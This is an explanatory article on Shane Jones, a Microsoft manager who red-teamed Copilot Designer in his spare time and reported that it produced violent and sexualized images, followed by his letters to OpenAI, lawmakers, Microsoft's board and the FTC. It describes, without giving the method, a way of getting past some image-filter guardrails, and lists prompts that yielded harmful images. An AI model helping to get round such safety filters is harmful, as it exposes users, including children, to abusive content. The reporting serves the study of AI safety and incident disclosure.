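# Shane Jones: the Microsoft engineering manager who warned about Copilot Designer

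## His job at Microsoft and how it related to the company's AI products

Shane Jones is a software engineer who became publicly known in March 2024, when he was a manager at Microsoft, for warning that the company's AI product Copilot Designer was unsafe. Copilot Designer is a consumer tool that makes images from written descriptions. Jones had been testing it in his own time since late 2023 and thought it produced violent and sexual images far too readily, sometimes when the request contained nothing violent or sexual. On March 6, 2024, after pressing the company to act for about three months, he wrote to Microsoft's board of directors and to the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator. He had already published an open letter to OpenAI, whose model generated the images, but deleted it because, he says, Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. He told the Associated Press that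 he considered himself a whistleblower.

### Title and tenure

Little about his career is public. CNBC, which broke the story of the March letters, reported that he had worked at Microsoft for six years and was a "principal software engineering manager" at the headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Higgins (2024) gave six and a half years in *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech*, an article for the trade publication IT Brew. The two figures agree if CNBC was counting whole years, and he would then have joined Microsoft in about the autumn of 2017.

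Jones's *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024) contains his letter to the board and the earlier letters he attached to it. In each, he introduces himself as a "Principal Software Engineering Lead" rather than an engineering manager. In ordinary industry usage, both titles describe much the same post, a senior engineer responsible for the work of other engineers, and the difference does not affect the dispute. None of the press reports gave his team's name or size, and neither they nor his letters mentioned where he worked before Microsoft.

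Reporters contradicted one another about how closely his job was related to Copilot Designer, the tool he was criticizing. To sort out their accounts, one has to know which company built which part of it.

### One model, two sets of guardrails

Microsoft launched Copilot Designer in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator and later renamed it. The tool used an OpenAI model, which by the time Jones tested it was DALL·E 3, released in October 2023. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the model's risks and the company's preparations for releasing it, describes a system that takes a text prompt and generates a new image. OpenAI trained it on captioned images, some from publicly available sources and some licensed. Many of Microsoft's AI tools contained the DALL-E model, according to The Star's *Microsoft staffer warns regulators about harmful AI content* (2024).

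Before companies offer a model like this to the public, they normally add guardrails, which are filters and rules meant to block harmful requests and images. OpenAI described its safeguards in a January 2024 statement to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. It said it had filtered the most explicit sexual and violent material out of the model's training data and had developed image classifiers, programs that recognize kinds of pictures, to steer the model away from harmful ones. It said it had also added safeguards to its own products, ChatGPT and the interface through which outside developers use DALL-E. These declined requests for a public figure by name, refused messages that broke OpenAI's policies and filtered every image before the user saw it.

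The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* explains that ChatGPT altered users' prompts before passing them to the image model, using lists that included the names of famous people and of artists whose style users might want to imitate. OpenAI had also trained a classifier to spot sexist or "racy" pictures and stop their generation.

Microsoft put a layer of its own around the model. In the announcement Microsoft's *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create for free*, the company promised a content moderation system that would remove harmful or inappropriate images, and said it had trained this system to avoid nudity, violence, hate speech and illegal activities. It also added an invisible watermark recording that an AI had made the picture and when, which helps to trace an image but blocks nothing. So a person who typed a request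 into ChatGPT and a person who typed the same request into Copilot Designer were both using DALL·E 3, though perhaps not identical versions of it, and the filters between them and the model were different. (OpenAI still stacks its safeguards in this way. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, on a more recent image model, the company lists checks on the request, on any picture the user uploads and on the finished image.)

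Jones told the AP that the "core issue" was in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful pictures because OpenAI and Microsoft had put different safeguards on their products. He added in a text message that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer.

That is his judgment, and the AP did not report a side-by-side test. OpenAI's documents offer some support for it, for at least one kind of image. OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card that an early version of DALL·E 3 could turn harmless prompts into suggestive pictures, especially of women, and it had trained the "racy" classifier to detect them. Jones wrote to the board that the version Copilot Designer used still had this fault.

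The remark fits less well with what he had asked for in December 2023. His open letter to OpenAI called for DALL·E 3 to be withdrawn from all products, including OpenAI's own, and argued that adding filters to a dangerous model after training was not enough. If ChatGPT's filters caught many of the problems, filtering worked better than he had allowed, and Microsoft could have fixed a good deal without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been thinking of different faults, since the December letter grew out of a way of getting around the filters, while his March complaint was largely about normal use of the tool. Either way, the remark moved responsibility toward Microsoft, because Copilot Designer carried its name and used its filter. In January, Microsoft had answered him by telling GeekWire that his report "concerned an OpenAI product".

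### What reporters wrote about his role

As far as anyone has reported, Jones worked on neither the model nor the Microsoft layer. He told CNBC that he did not work on Copilot professionally. The Decoder (2024) reported that he had no part in developing the image generator and tested it in his spare time. In a post to colleagues in February 2024, a few weeks before the press coverage, he wrote that he respected the work "the Copilot Designer team" was doing and that "they" faced an uphill battle, which suggests he was not on that team.

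The AP story exists in at least two versions. O'Brien's *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* describes Jones as an engineering lead "whose job involves working on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers". Fortune ran O'Brien's story as *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024), without that clause. Fortune's version also lacks other details, such as Jones's request for a different age rating, so most likely the AP expanded the story during the day and Fortune ran an earlier version. The omission doesn't mean the AP retracted the clause, but the only specific description of his duties appears in just one version of the story.

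The half sentence is also ambiguous, because "retail customers" can mean ordinary consumers or shops and chains that buy software from Microsoft. If it means shops and chains, his work had little to do with a consumer image generator. If it means consumers, his work was closer, but Microsoft sold many AI products to consumers, and a manager could easily work on one of them without working on Copilot Designer. Both readings are consistent with what he told CNBC.

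GeekWire called him "a Microsoft AI engineering leader", IT Brew used nearly the same phrase, and CNBC introduced him as an artificial intelligence engineer. The title he gave in his letters does not include "AI". The journalists' descriptions are compatible with the AP's clause and are fair shorthand if that clause is right, but a reader could take them to mean that he helped build the product he was warning about, and there is no evidence of that.

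### Red-teaming as a job and in spare time

The testing was not Jones's job, although some reports said it was. The mistake comes from the term "red-teaming", which covers both paid and unpaid work. Red-teaming means testing a product by deliberately looking for ways it fails or causes harm. For an image generator, it consists largely of writing prompts. The tester tries to get a picture that the guardrails should have stopped, or checks what an innocent phrase produces, and records the result. Companies use red-teaming to find new risks and to check whether their remedies for known ones work. OpenAI had outside experts red-team DALL·E 3 before its release.

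Microsoft said that its dedicated red teams worked continually to identify, prioritize and address possible safety issues, and that Jones was not associated with any of them. The statement appeared in TechTarget's *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI* and Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws*. Microsoft's *Daniel Jones*, a staff profile of a different employee with the same surname, gives an idea of what red team work involves. He is a safety researcher in the company's AI Red Team, and his listed duties include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, developing methods for testing at scale and working with other disciplines to reduce the risks.

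Testing AI was not Shane Jones's job at Microsoft. CNBC placed him among "an army of employees and outsiders" who choose to test the company's AI in their free time. But the same sentence begins by calling him a red teamer, which seems to have started the confusion about his job. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot*, which credits CNBC, describes him as "working as a red-teamer tasked with testing this technology". Duffy's CNN story, *Microsoft employee*, reports that Jones told the board he works on "red teaming", which sounds like a job description.

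Jones told the board that he had spent most of his "personal research and red teaming efforts" on DALL·E 3 and Copilot Designer. He had written to lawmakers in January of "my own independent research" and to colleagues in February of "my own personal red teaming work". He wrote all three before the CNN and GZERO stories appeared, so he was not adjusting his account to fit Microsoft's. He and the company agree that nobody had assigned him to test the tool.

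The two kinds of testing differ partly in access. A dedicated team has a mandate, colleagues, and the job of getting faults dealt with as well as finding them. A volunteer mostly has the product, as any customer does, and someone else has to act on what he finds. Microsoft described steps for handling Jones's concerns that a tester inside the product team would presumably not have needed. The company said it had recommended its in-product feedback tools and internal reporting channels to him so that it could "validate and test his concerns". It said it had also arranged meetings for him with product leaders and responsible AI staff, and had encouraged him to create an anonymous ID so that the product team could look up his prompts and the resulting images and try to reproduce them.

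Microsoft's remark about its red teams is therefore accurate about Jones's status, but it has no bearing on whether the tool really produced the pictures. Finding them didn't require a special role. CNBC's journalists tried similar prompts and got similar results.

His position limits some of his other claims. From the outside, he could collect striking examples, but he could not see the training data or measure how often ordinary users ran into such images. He was inferring from the pictures when he told CNBC that his tests had given him a first insight into what the dataset "probably was".

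As an employee, Jones had information that a customer would not have had. He told CNBC that, from what he had gathered internally, the Copilot team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day. He said he had heard in meetings that the team was dealing with only the most egregious issues and did not have the people or money to investigate all the risks.

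## November 2023 to January 2024: first tests, a deleted letter and an appeal to lawmakers

According to CNBC, Jones began testing in November 2023. The earliest event in his own letters is his discovery of a flaw in DALL·E 3, which he dated to early December. On December 14 he wrote that he had found it two weeks earlier, or about November 30, and he reported it on December 1, so his dates agree to within about a day.

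He called the flaw a vulnerability, the computer security term for a weakness that people can exploit, and said it let users get past some of the guardrails and make violent, disturbing pictures. He has never published the method.

### The report of December 1

Jones told GeekWire that he reported the flaw to his managers on December 1 and that they told him to also file it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The person who handled the report replied the same day that the team monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cyber security threats, that the flaw did not seem to affect either, and that Jones should try OpenAI's website. The message ended, "I am proceeding with case closure." Jones passed the reply on to his managers.

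Nothing in the reply, as Jones quoted it, suggests that anyone tried the method. The security staff decided only that the flaw was outside their remit, which was defensible because their system exists to catch intruders and nobody had broken into anything. But Microsoft was offering the same model to the public under its own name, and closing the case left Jones with no one at the company who was responsible for the problem.

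Microsoft later told Engadget that its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's AI rules, had set up an internal tool for reporting concerns about AI models. The statement appears in Gadgetblog's *Microsoft’s legal department allegedly silenced an engineer who raised concerns*, a repost of Engadget's article. Microsoft did not say when the tool came into use, and Jones mentioned only Report It Now in his December 1 account.

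Others had run into the same difficulty. In late 2023 an artist named Josh McDuffie got Copilot Designer, then called Bing Image Creator, to produce gory pictures of politicians and members of ethnic minorities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 621* dates the case to November 10. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads*, McDuffie and the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler sent Microsoft feedback through the usual forms for weeks but heard nothing until Fowler asked about the pictures as a reporter. Both also submitted the method to a Microsoft bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Microsoft rejected both submissions because the problem did not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. A spokesman acknowledged to Fowler that the company could have done more.

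Reporting was still awkward more than two years later. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they differed widely in what they accepted. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed. Companies did not, by default, share reports with others affected by the same flaw, so a person who found a flaw in a widely used model had to report it to each company separately. Jones had been in roughly that position with one model and two companies, although he worked for one of them. OpenAI has since opened a channel for reports of this general kind, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, which covers problems that "fall outside conventional security vulnerabilities but still pose real risks". Staff can move a report between the safety and security programs if it reaches the wrong team.

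On December 9, 2023, Jones submitted the details through OpenAI's website, as the Report It Now message had suggested. He says he got no answer.

### The open letter to OpenAI

On the morning of December 14 he published a letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He addressed it to OpenAI's directors, Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and to Microsoft as an observer on the board. He noted that the opinions in it were his own. The text survives as an attachment in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*.

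Jones urged OpenAI to suspend DALL·E 3 immediately, both in its own products and in its API for outside developers. His first reason was the vulnerability, which he said OpenAI still had not fixed that morning. A fix would not have satisfied him, because while looking into the flaw he had come to think the model itself was dangerous. It could make "reprehensible images" once a user got past the filters. He thought these images threatened the mental health of children and of people affected by mass shootings, domestic violence or hate crimes, but he cited no studies or cases.

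He therefore asked for a review of every stage of the model's development and release, starting with the training data, where OpenAI should find and remove harmful material. He wrote that adding filters to a dangerous model after training was not enough, especially when nobody had tested the filters rigorously and they "rely on AI to monitor AI". He expected OpenAI would probably have to retrain DALL·E 3 before releasing it again, and asked the directors to put safety ahead of commercialization.

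The idea is sound because users keep finding new wordings for harmful requests that a filter has to catch, while a model trained on few gory images is less able to produce them. OpenAI had filtered its training data and also added checks afterward. The system card lists several, including refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that examine the request, and blocklists. Jones and OpenAI disagreed about how much harmful material remained in the data, which Jones could only guess from the pictures. Filters would still have been needed with cleaner data, because a model can combine separately harmless things, such as a real person's face and an invented scene, into a harmful picture.

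The text of the letter included no sample images and did not describe the method. Omitting the method from a public post was prudent, but it left a director who read the letter with only Jones's word for what he had found.

### The deletion

Jones told his managers about the post himself. He wrote that he did so promptly because Microsoft was an observer on OpenAI's board and he had already shared his concerns with his managers. Shortly afterwards, his manager told him that CELA, Microsoft's legal department, demanded that he delete it. According to Jones's January letter, also in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, the manager said that the lawyers would email their specific justification very soon, but that he must delete the post immediately.

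He "reluctantly" complied. He says the email never came. Over the next month he asked repeatedly for an explanation, and he offered information that could help fix the flaw and ideas for making image generators safer. By January 30 the legal department had not communicated with him directly. In March he still did not know whether Microsoft had delivered the letter to OpenAI's board.

All of this comes from Jones, who heard of the demand only through his manager, but Microsoft did not deny it in its statements to GeekWire and Engadget. The company said it had wanted to test his concerns "before escalating it publicly", which suggests that it objected to the publicity. Jones suspected that the lawyers wanted to prevent bad press. They may have had a more ordinary reason, since few companies would be happy to see a manager publicly call for the withdrawal of a partner's product or announce that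 its filters had a vulnerability, but there is no way to tell without the promised email.

### The letter to lawmakers

In late January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X, which temporarily blocked searches for her name, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group dedicated to abusive images of women. It reported that the group commonly used Microsoft Designer, an app that relied on DALL·E 3, as Copilot Designer did.

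On January 30 Jones wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Attorney General Bob Ferguson, all of Washington State. He told them about the vulnerability and the deleted post, and described the Swift images as an example of the abuse he had been concerned about. "Microsoft was aware of these vulnerabilities and the potential for abuse," he wrote.

That sentence suggests a closer connection than the evidence supports. Engadget's reporter, in the article that Gadgetblog reposted, wrote that it was unclear whether the Swift images were related to the flaw Jones had reported. In his December letter, Jones had warned of violent pictures but had not mentioned sexual ones or fakes of real people. If 404 Media was right, users in both cases had found ways around the filters on a DALL·E 3 product.

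Microsoft did not accept that Designer was responsible. In GeekWire's *Asked about Taylor Swift AI deepfake images*, a spokesperson said it was unclear where the pictures came from, but the company had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution". According to Neowin, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Designer had made them. However, 404 Media reported that Microsoft had closed the loophole after learning of it.

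NBC was due to broadcast an interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that evening. In an excerpt, Nadella was asked about the Swift images. He called the matter "alarming and terrible" and said "we have to act", though GeekWire could not tell whether he meant this case or deepfakes in general. He also said Microsoft had a responsibility to put guardrails around the technology, and called for shared norms and for law enforcement and technology companies to work together.

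Jones asked the four officials to look into the risks of DALL·E 3 and similar systems, and into how the companies that built and marketed them were governing themselves. He also wanted the government to create a way to report and track specific AI risks, and to reassure employees of AI companies that they could raise concerns without retaliation. His experience in December helps explain the request. Microsoft's security staff had closed his case, OpenAI had not replied, and Microsoft had made him withdraw the public letter he wrote next. A government office would not have had a commercial interest in the product. Jones accepted that legislation would take time, but thought companies should answer for the safety of their products in the meantime.

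In the letter, Jones accused Microsoft of "efforts to silence me", meaning the deletion and the legal department's refusal to explain it. He did not say the company had disciplined him. GeekWire asked whether he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection as one if necessary, and he said yes. No court had considered whether he qualified as one.

### Did the technique work?

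Microsoft and OpenAI both responded on the day the letter became public and said Jones was wrong about the flaw. Microsoft told GeekWire it had investigated and confirmed that his techniques did not get past the filters on any of its image generators. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and that the technique "does not bypass our safety systems". In an updated statement, Microsoft added that one of its senior product leaders had shared Jones's feedback with OpenAI.

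Jones replied the same evening. He objected to the suggestion that he had skipped the internal channels and produced the Report It Now exchange as evidence. Microsoft had said it was "connecting with this colleague" about any remaining concerns, but Jones said that as of 5 p.m. nobody from the company had contacted him about them. He still described the vulnerability as real and offered to help OpenAI fix it.

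Jones says he reported the flaw to OpenAI on December 9, but OpenAI told Engadget that it received his report on December 1. GeekWire quoted the same sentence from OpenAI with an ellipsis in place of the date. Most likely, the Microsoft product leader passed the report on as soon as Jones raised it, and Jones then filed it again without knowing it had already been sent. If so, OpenAI may have finished its investigation before Jones published his open letter, and he would have had no way of knowing. Neither company said that anyone had told him the result.

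Jones and the companies may all have described their tests accurately. Jones claimed to have bypassed *some* of the guardrails, while the companies denied that he had bypassed their safety systems, and a request can pass one check and fail the next. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Jones also said that the method produced violent images. But the companies may have considered those images within their rules, or they may have tested a different product from the one he used. Jones referred to "OpenAI's deployment" of the model, which suggests ChatGPT or OpenAI's developer interface, but he did not name the product in his letters. Microsoft's denial covered only its own tools. The choice of product could easily have changed the result, since OpenAI's filters blocked a request from McDuffie that got through Microsoft's.

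Developers told Longpre and colleagues that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model's version and how the user accessed it, whether through a website, a developer interface or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. It is unknown how much of this information Jones supplied in December.

An outsider would need the method to check any of these explanations, and Jones had good reason to keep it private, since publishing it would have shown others how to make the pictures. The companies gave no details of their tests, such as how many attempts they made, when, or on which version of the model. An image generator can return a different picture each time it receives the same request, so a few attempts could not show how often the method worked. The harmful images that Jones collected later do not help much, because many of them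 came from ordinary requests. Microsoft had also strengthened its filters after the Swift images spread, so by the time the dispute became public, even someone who knew the method could no longer have tried it on Microsoft's tools as they were in December.

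## February and March 2024: the internal post and the letters to the board and the regulator

In February 2024 Jones met staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its chair, Maria Cantwell, was one of the senators he had written to in January. In letters written after the meeting, he said only that it had taken place and that he had given documents to the staff. He also offered those documents to Microsoft's board.

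### The post of February 14

Jones was also still trying to persuade his own company. On February 14 he posted a message titled "Copilot Designer Generating Harmful Content" in the Senior Leader Connection community on Viva Engage, Microsoft's internal social network. He later told the board that it had drawn more than 70,000 views. By that count, the post reached a sizable share of Microsoft's roughly 220,000 employees at the time, even if many people opened it twice. *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* includes the text as an attachment to the board letter.

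Jones wanted Microsoft to temporarily withdraw Copilot Designer while the company fixed "systemic problems" with the tool and its use of DALL·E 3. He repeated Nadella's words from the interview about the Taylor Swift images, "we have to act." This request was narrower than the one he made in December, when he called on OpenAI to withdraw the model everywhere, and Microsoft could grant it without anyone else's agreement.

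Most of the post described images the tool had made. Jones wrote that when he typed only "car accident", it drew a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car, and women in lingerie sitting on the hood or walking in front. The phrase "pro choice" routinely gave results he called insensitive or outright alarming. When he asked for teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, he got "endless images" of kids with realistic guns. He had reported the gun pictures before and shared the car pictures with the Office of Responsible AI.

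Jones gave Microsoft some credit, writing that Copilot Designer did "a pretty good job" of detecting pictures with widespread gun violence and blood. This concession makes the rest of the post more believable, since someone trying to make the tool look as bad as possible would have left it out.

### What he told the FTC

Microsoft kept the tool online. Three weeks later, on March 6, Jones wrote to FTC chair Lina Khan. According to CNN, he also published the letter on LinkedIn, where he had earlier posted and then deleted his letter to OpenAI.

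In his letter to Khan, Jones complained that Microsoft marketed Copilot Designer as safe for everyone, "including children of any age", although it knew internally that the tool had systemic problems, and that the product carried no adequate warning. He had repeatedly urged the company to withdraw it. When Microsoft refused, he suggested that it at least add disclosures and change the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+", but by his account it did neither.

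The "Everyone" age rating is Jones's best evidence that Microsoft presented the image generator as safe for children. He quoted no statement by the company saying so, but a parent who saw the rating would reasonably take it to mean that. If Jones is right, Microsoft left the rating in place after one of its own engineers had told it what images the tool could produce. He also quoted the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." from a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot, but that is most naturally read as a claim about availability, and Copilot was the name of a family of products.

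Jones wanted the FTC to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers who might recommend the tool for schoolwork, and hoped it would work with companies to disclose AI risks more prominently. US law allows the FTC to act against companies that deceive consumers, and a lawyer could have tried to build such a case from his account, but Jones cited no law and asked for no investigation or penalty. Some headlines made the letter sound more drastic, such as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*. Jones had asked Microsoft to stop offering the tool, but he did not ask the FTC to force it to.

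### What he asked of the board

He addressed the other letter to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which was chaired by Penny Pritzker and whose other members were Reid Hoffman, John W. Stanton and Emma Walmsley. He asked the committee for three inquiries.

One was an independent investigation into whether CELA, Microsoft's legal department, had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete the December letter. His argument depended on OpenAI's structure. A nonprofit board governed the company under a charter that described its primary duty as "to humanity", while Microsoft was an investor with an observer on that board. If Microsoft's lawyers had kept a safety warning from the directors to protect a product, they had put Microsoft's business ahead of that duty. But Jones described an order to delete a public post. He did not say that anyone had forbidden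 him to send the directors the same text privately, so the facts he gave only weakly support the claim that CELA "interfered".

He also wanted an independent investigation of management's decisions to keep marketing AI products with "significant public safety risks" without disclosing what it knew. Such an inquiry would have had to establish who knew what and when, and Jones's earlier warnings would have helped. He had sent reports to the Office of Responsible AI, posted where thousands of colleagues could read him, and met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer. Finally, he asked for an independent review of how Microsoft reported AI incidents and trained its staff to report them.

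Jones did not ask the board to withdraw the tool, although the early AP story by O'Brien said he did. The later version, carried by The Durango Herald, described the letter as a request for an investigation and said Jones had separately demanded that the company withdraw the tool. He came closest to asking the board for a withdrawal when he compared Microsoft with Google. Google had just suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people, after it drew people of color in response to prompts such as "1943 German Soldier", and its chief executive had written to employees about the problem. Jones thought Microsoft should act at least as quickly. He told the committee that the company could disclose known risks voluntarily, without waiting for regulation.

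### Why "car accident" mattered

With the letter, Jones emailed the committee a link to an archive of more than 200 pictures made with Copilot Designer. The published letter does not include the pictures, so outsiders have had to rely on his descriptions and the examples he showed to journalists.

Jones chose the prompt "car accident" as his example in the letter to Khan. This example is less gruesome than some of the others but matters more to his argument, because the user asks for nothing sexual. When someone requests teenagers with assault rifles and gets them, the fault is in a filter that should have refused, and the company can put some of the blame on the user. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Copilot Generates Demons When Prompted for Abortion Rights Images, Employee Says* reports that Microsoft had done this a week earlier, when it said that a user had been "hacking" its Copilot chatbot to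 get disturbing answers.

The prompt "car accident" involves no hacking, and a filter that checks prompts won't flag it. The system therefore has to catch the problem in the finished picture or prevent the model from generating it. A child making a road safety poster could innocently come across such a picture, so the example strongly supports a warning label and a higher age rating.

OpenAI had described this fault before Jones tested anything. The DALL·E 3 system card, published on October 3, 2023, said that certain harmless prompts "could occasionally lead DALL·E-early to generate suggestive or borderline racy content", and that this was "particularly salient for images of women". One example was a prompt for a person enjoying a picnic in a park. The card added that studies had found suggestive images of this kind harmful to the psychological and physical well-being of girls and women.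 Jones copied the passage accurately into his February post and both March letters.

He did not mention that "DALL·E-early" was a prototype that OpenAI had tried out with a small number of users, or that OpenAI went on to describe a remedy. When a classifier judged a picture to be racy, the system sent the prompt back to the model with a special flag. On the second attempt, the classifier steered the model away from racy content as it generated the image. OpenAI reported that on a set of prompts chosen to provoke the fault, the rate fell to 0.7 percent in the released version.

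The passage therefore shows that OpenAI knew of the fault before release. Microsoft very likely knew too, since OpenAI thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams in the same document for helping with safe deployment. But the passage cannot show that the fault was still present in Copilot Designer in 2024, and Jones relied on his own pictures to show that.

The 0.7 percent figure does not refute him either. OpenAI warned that the same model could produce different results in ChatGPT and in its developer interface because their safeguards differed. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft used the step that sends prompts back. The classifier also had trouble with pictures in which only a small area was offensive, which could easily include a half-dressed figure in a street scene. In OpenAI's test of 64 difficult images, many of this kind, improvements raised the number it caught from 1 to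 50, but it still missed 14.

A persistent tester would find some bad pictures even if OpenAI's figure held for Copilot Designer. If each attempt at such a prompt had an independent 0.7 percent chance of producing a bad picture, a person who made 100 attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one. Jones got several from the same two words, which suggests that he tried many times or that this prompt was worse than most.

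The system card could have given Jones further support for his suspicions about the training data. OpenAI had loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow ones, aimed at material such as graphic sexual content. It had a decent reason, since the broad filters removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to generate images of women. But the change presumably also left a larger number of mildly sexualized pictures of women in the data.

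### The other pictures and the attempts to reproduce them

The remaining categories Jones listed for the FTC included conspiracy theories, religion, political bias, underage drinking and drug use, and the misuse of trademarks and copyrights.

Higgins reports that the results for "pro-choice" included a demon about to eat an infant, and Darth Vader holding a lightsaber beside mutated infants. Opponents of abortion may have made many of the training pictures captioned with that phrase, but this is a guess that only OpenAI could check. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* mentions a picture of Elsa, from the Disney film *Frozen*, holding a Palestinian flag in front of destroyed buildings in Gaza. Jones told CNBC that such pictures suggested that "a more substantial guardrail" than the one for copyrighted characters had failed.

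CNBC's journalists then tried the tool. According to GZERO Media, they reproduced images of demons and monsters alongside abortion-rights terms, teenagers with assault rifles, sexualized women in violent scenes, and underage drinking and drug use. This is the most important evidence in Jones's favor because it doesn't rely on his own account of the images.

Others who tested the tool had mixed results. Gizmodo could not produce similar images. Avram Piltch, writing an opinion piece for Tom's Hardware, asked for an "Elsa-branded pistol" and got a gun with snowflakes on it, which shows only that the tool did not refuse the request. His other test was closer to the "car accident" prompt, because it did not ask for anything offensive. He typed "Jewish boss" several times, and almost every picture showed a stereotyped ultra-Orthodox man, often comical or menacing. In one, a man with pointed ears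 and an evil grin sat with a monkey and a bunch of bananas.

Gizmodo may have failed to get the pictures because they were rare or because its reporter was unlucky. Microsoft may also have already been adjusting its filters, since it blocked several of the prompts soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

Neither Jones nor CNBC could say how often an ordinary user would have seen such pictures. Jones kept the pictures that went wrong but gave no count of how many he had generated altogether. Two hundred bad pictures would be far more serious out of 1,000 than out of 100,000, though even the lower rate would be awkward for an app rated "Everyone". CNBC established that the tool could produce these pictures, but not how common they were. In its summary of the FTC letter, CNN said that the tool made offensive images "frequently",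 but Jones had written only of a "tendency" to include a sexualized woman in "some of the pictures".

To find the rate of bad results, someone would have to run a long list of everyday prompts many times each and count them. Microsoft was in the best position to do that, and a low rate would have been a strong answer to Jones, but it gave no figure in its March statements to the press.

### The reporting process and Microsoft's reply

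Jones asked for a review of incident reporting because he had found it so hard to get his pictures to someone who could act on them. He told the board that Microsoft's processes were "confusing, inconsistent, and immature", unlike its system for cyber security threats, which he considered excellent.

The Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email alias that forwarded messages to five employees. People who wrote to it received no tracking number and no promise of when they would get an answer, and as far as Jones could tell, nobody monitored it around the clock. He knew of no system at Microsoft that tracked an AI problem from the first report to its resolution. A senior leader for Copilot Designer had also told him that the product team did not receive the reports sent to the office about its products.

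If that is right, Jones had been sending evidence to people who did not build the tool or pass the evidence to those who did. But the remark is second-hand, from a manager he did not name, and the office may have raised the problems with the team in some other way. Five recipients could also be enough if they can pass the work on to others.

The account is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement to Engadget five weeks earlier that the office had an internal tool for reporting concerns about AI models. The tool may not have covered finished products such as Copilot Designer, or Microsoft may not have made it well known to staff, since an engineer who had been reporting AI problems for three months knew only of an email address.

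Jones put the complaint more strongly to CNBC. In a remark that Higgins quotes, he said that if the product began spreading harmful images around the world, there was "no phone number to call and no way to escalate this". Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, because he had escalated his concerns as far as the managers in charge of the product. But that involved a series of meetings over several weeks, which was no substitute for an emergency procedure.

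Customers could use the product's own feedback tools, but Jones's figure of more than 1,000 messages a day suggests that these were overloaded. Most of the messages were presumably about ordinary faults, which would make a safety report harder to spot. This also weakens Microsoft's advice to Jones to use the same tools.

Microsoft's reply mostly described the channels it had recommended to Jones and the meetings it had arranged for him. Jones had already responded to part of this in his board letter, where he quoted an earlier Microsoft statement about its "robust internal reporting channels" and explained why he disagreed. Frank Shaw, a company spokesman, used the same phrase in a statement to The Verge, which techyes reprinted, and Microsoft repeated it in the statement to CNBC, which Windows Central printed at length.

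Jones and Microsoft largely agreed that he had used internal channels, and both said he had met people responsible for the product. Jones's complaint was that the tool remained available to everyone with the same rating and no adequate warning. Microsoft did not address the rating or the warning in its statements, and it did not deny that Copilot Designer had made the pictures.

Axios remarked that some of the pictures seemed less dangerous than others and that many were easy to find on social media and through search engines. Its example was the prompt "teenagers 420 party", which returned pictures of underage drinking and drug use. The point is fair for pictures of teenagers drinking but less convincing for the prompt "car accident", because someone who wants a picture of a crash has no reason to expect a woman in lingerie. Microsoft's tool also created the pictures, whereas a search engine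 finds existing ones, and Jones had asked in his February post whether the company wanted its watermark on them. But he had no evidence that any child had seen one of the pictures, so he could not show how much harm the tool added to what was already online.

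## After March 2024: what became of his requests

On the day Jones sent his letter, the FTC confirmed receiving it and declined to comment further, O'Brien reported. Nothing more is publicly known about its response. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, later reviewed the case. Its undated case study, *Shane Jones*, found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board had addressed any of his requests. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence does not prove that it did nothing. But Jones had mainly asked it to educate parents and teachers, which it could hardly have done in secret.

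A year later, Fortune (2025) reported on a broad FTC antitrust inquiry into Microsoft, which was not a response to Jones. Most of the questions dealt with software licensing, and about a third with Microsoft's AI business. One of the FTC's concerns was that Microsoft had canceled some of its own AI work after deciding to invest in OpenAI.

### The prompts Microsoft blocked

Microsoft acted faster. By March 8, two days after the letters, CNBC found that Copilot Designer was refusing the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", slang for cannabis. It also refused to draw teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles. The technology site Stuff (2024) tried the blocked phrases and got a message that something might have triggered Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reported that the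 filter also blocked the misspelling "pro choce".

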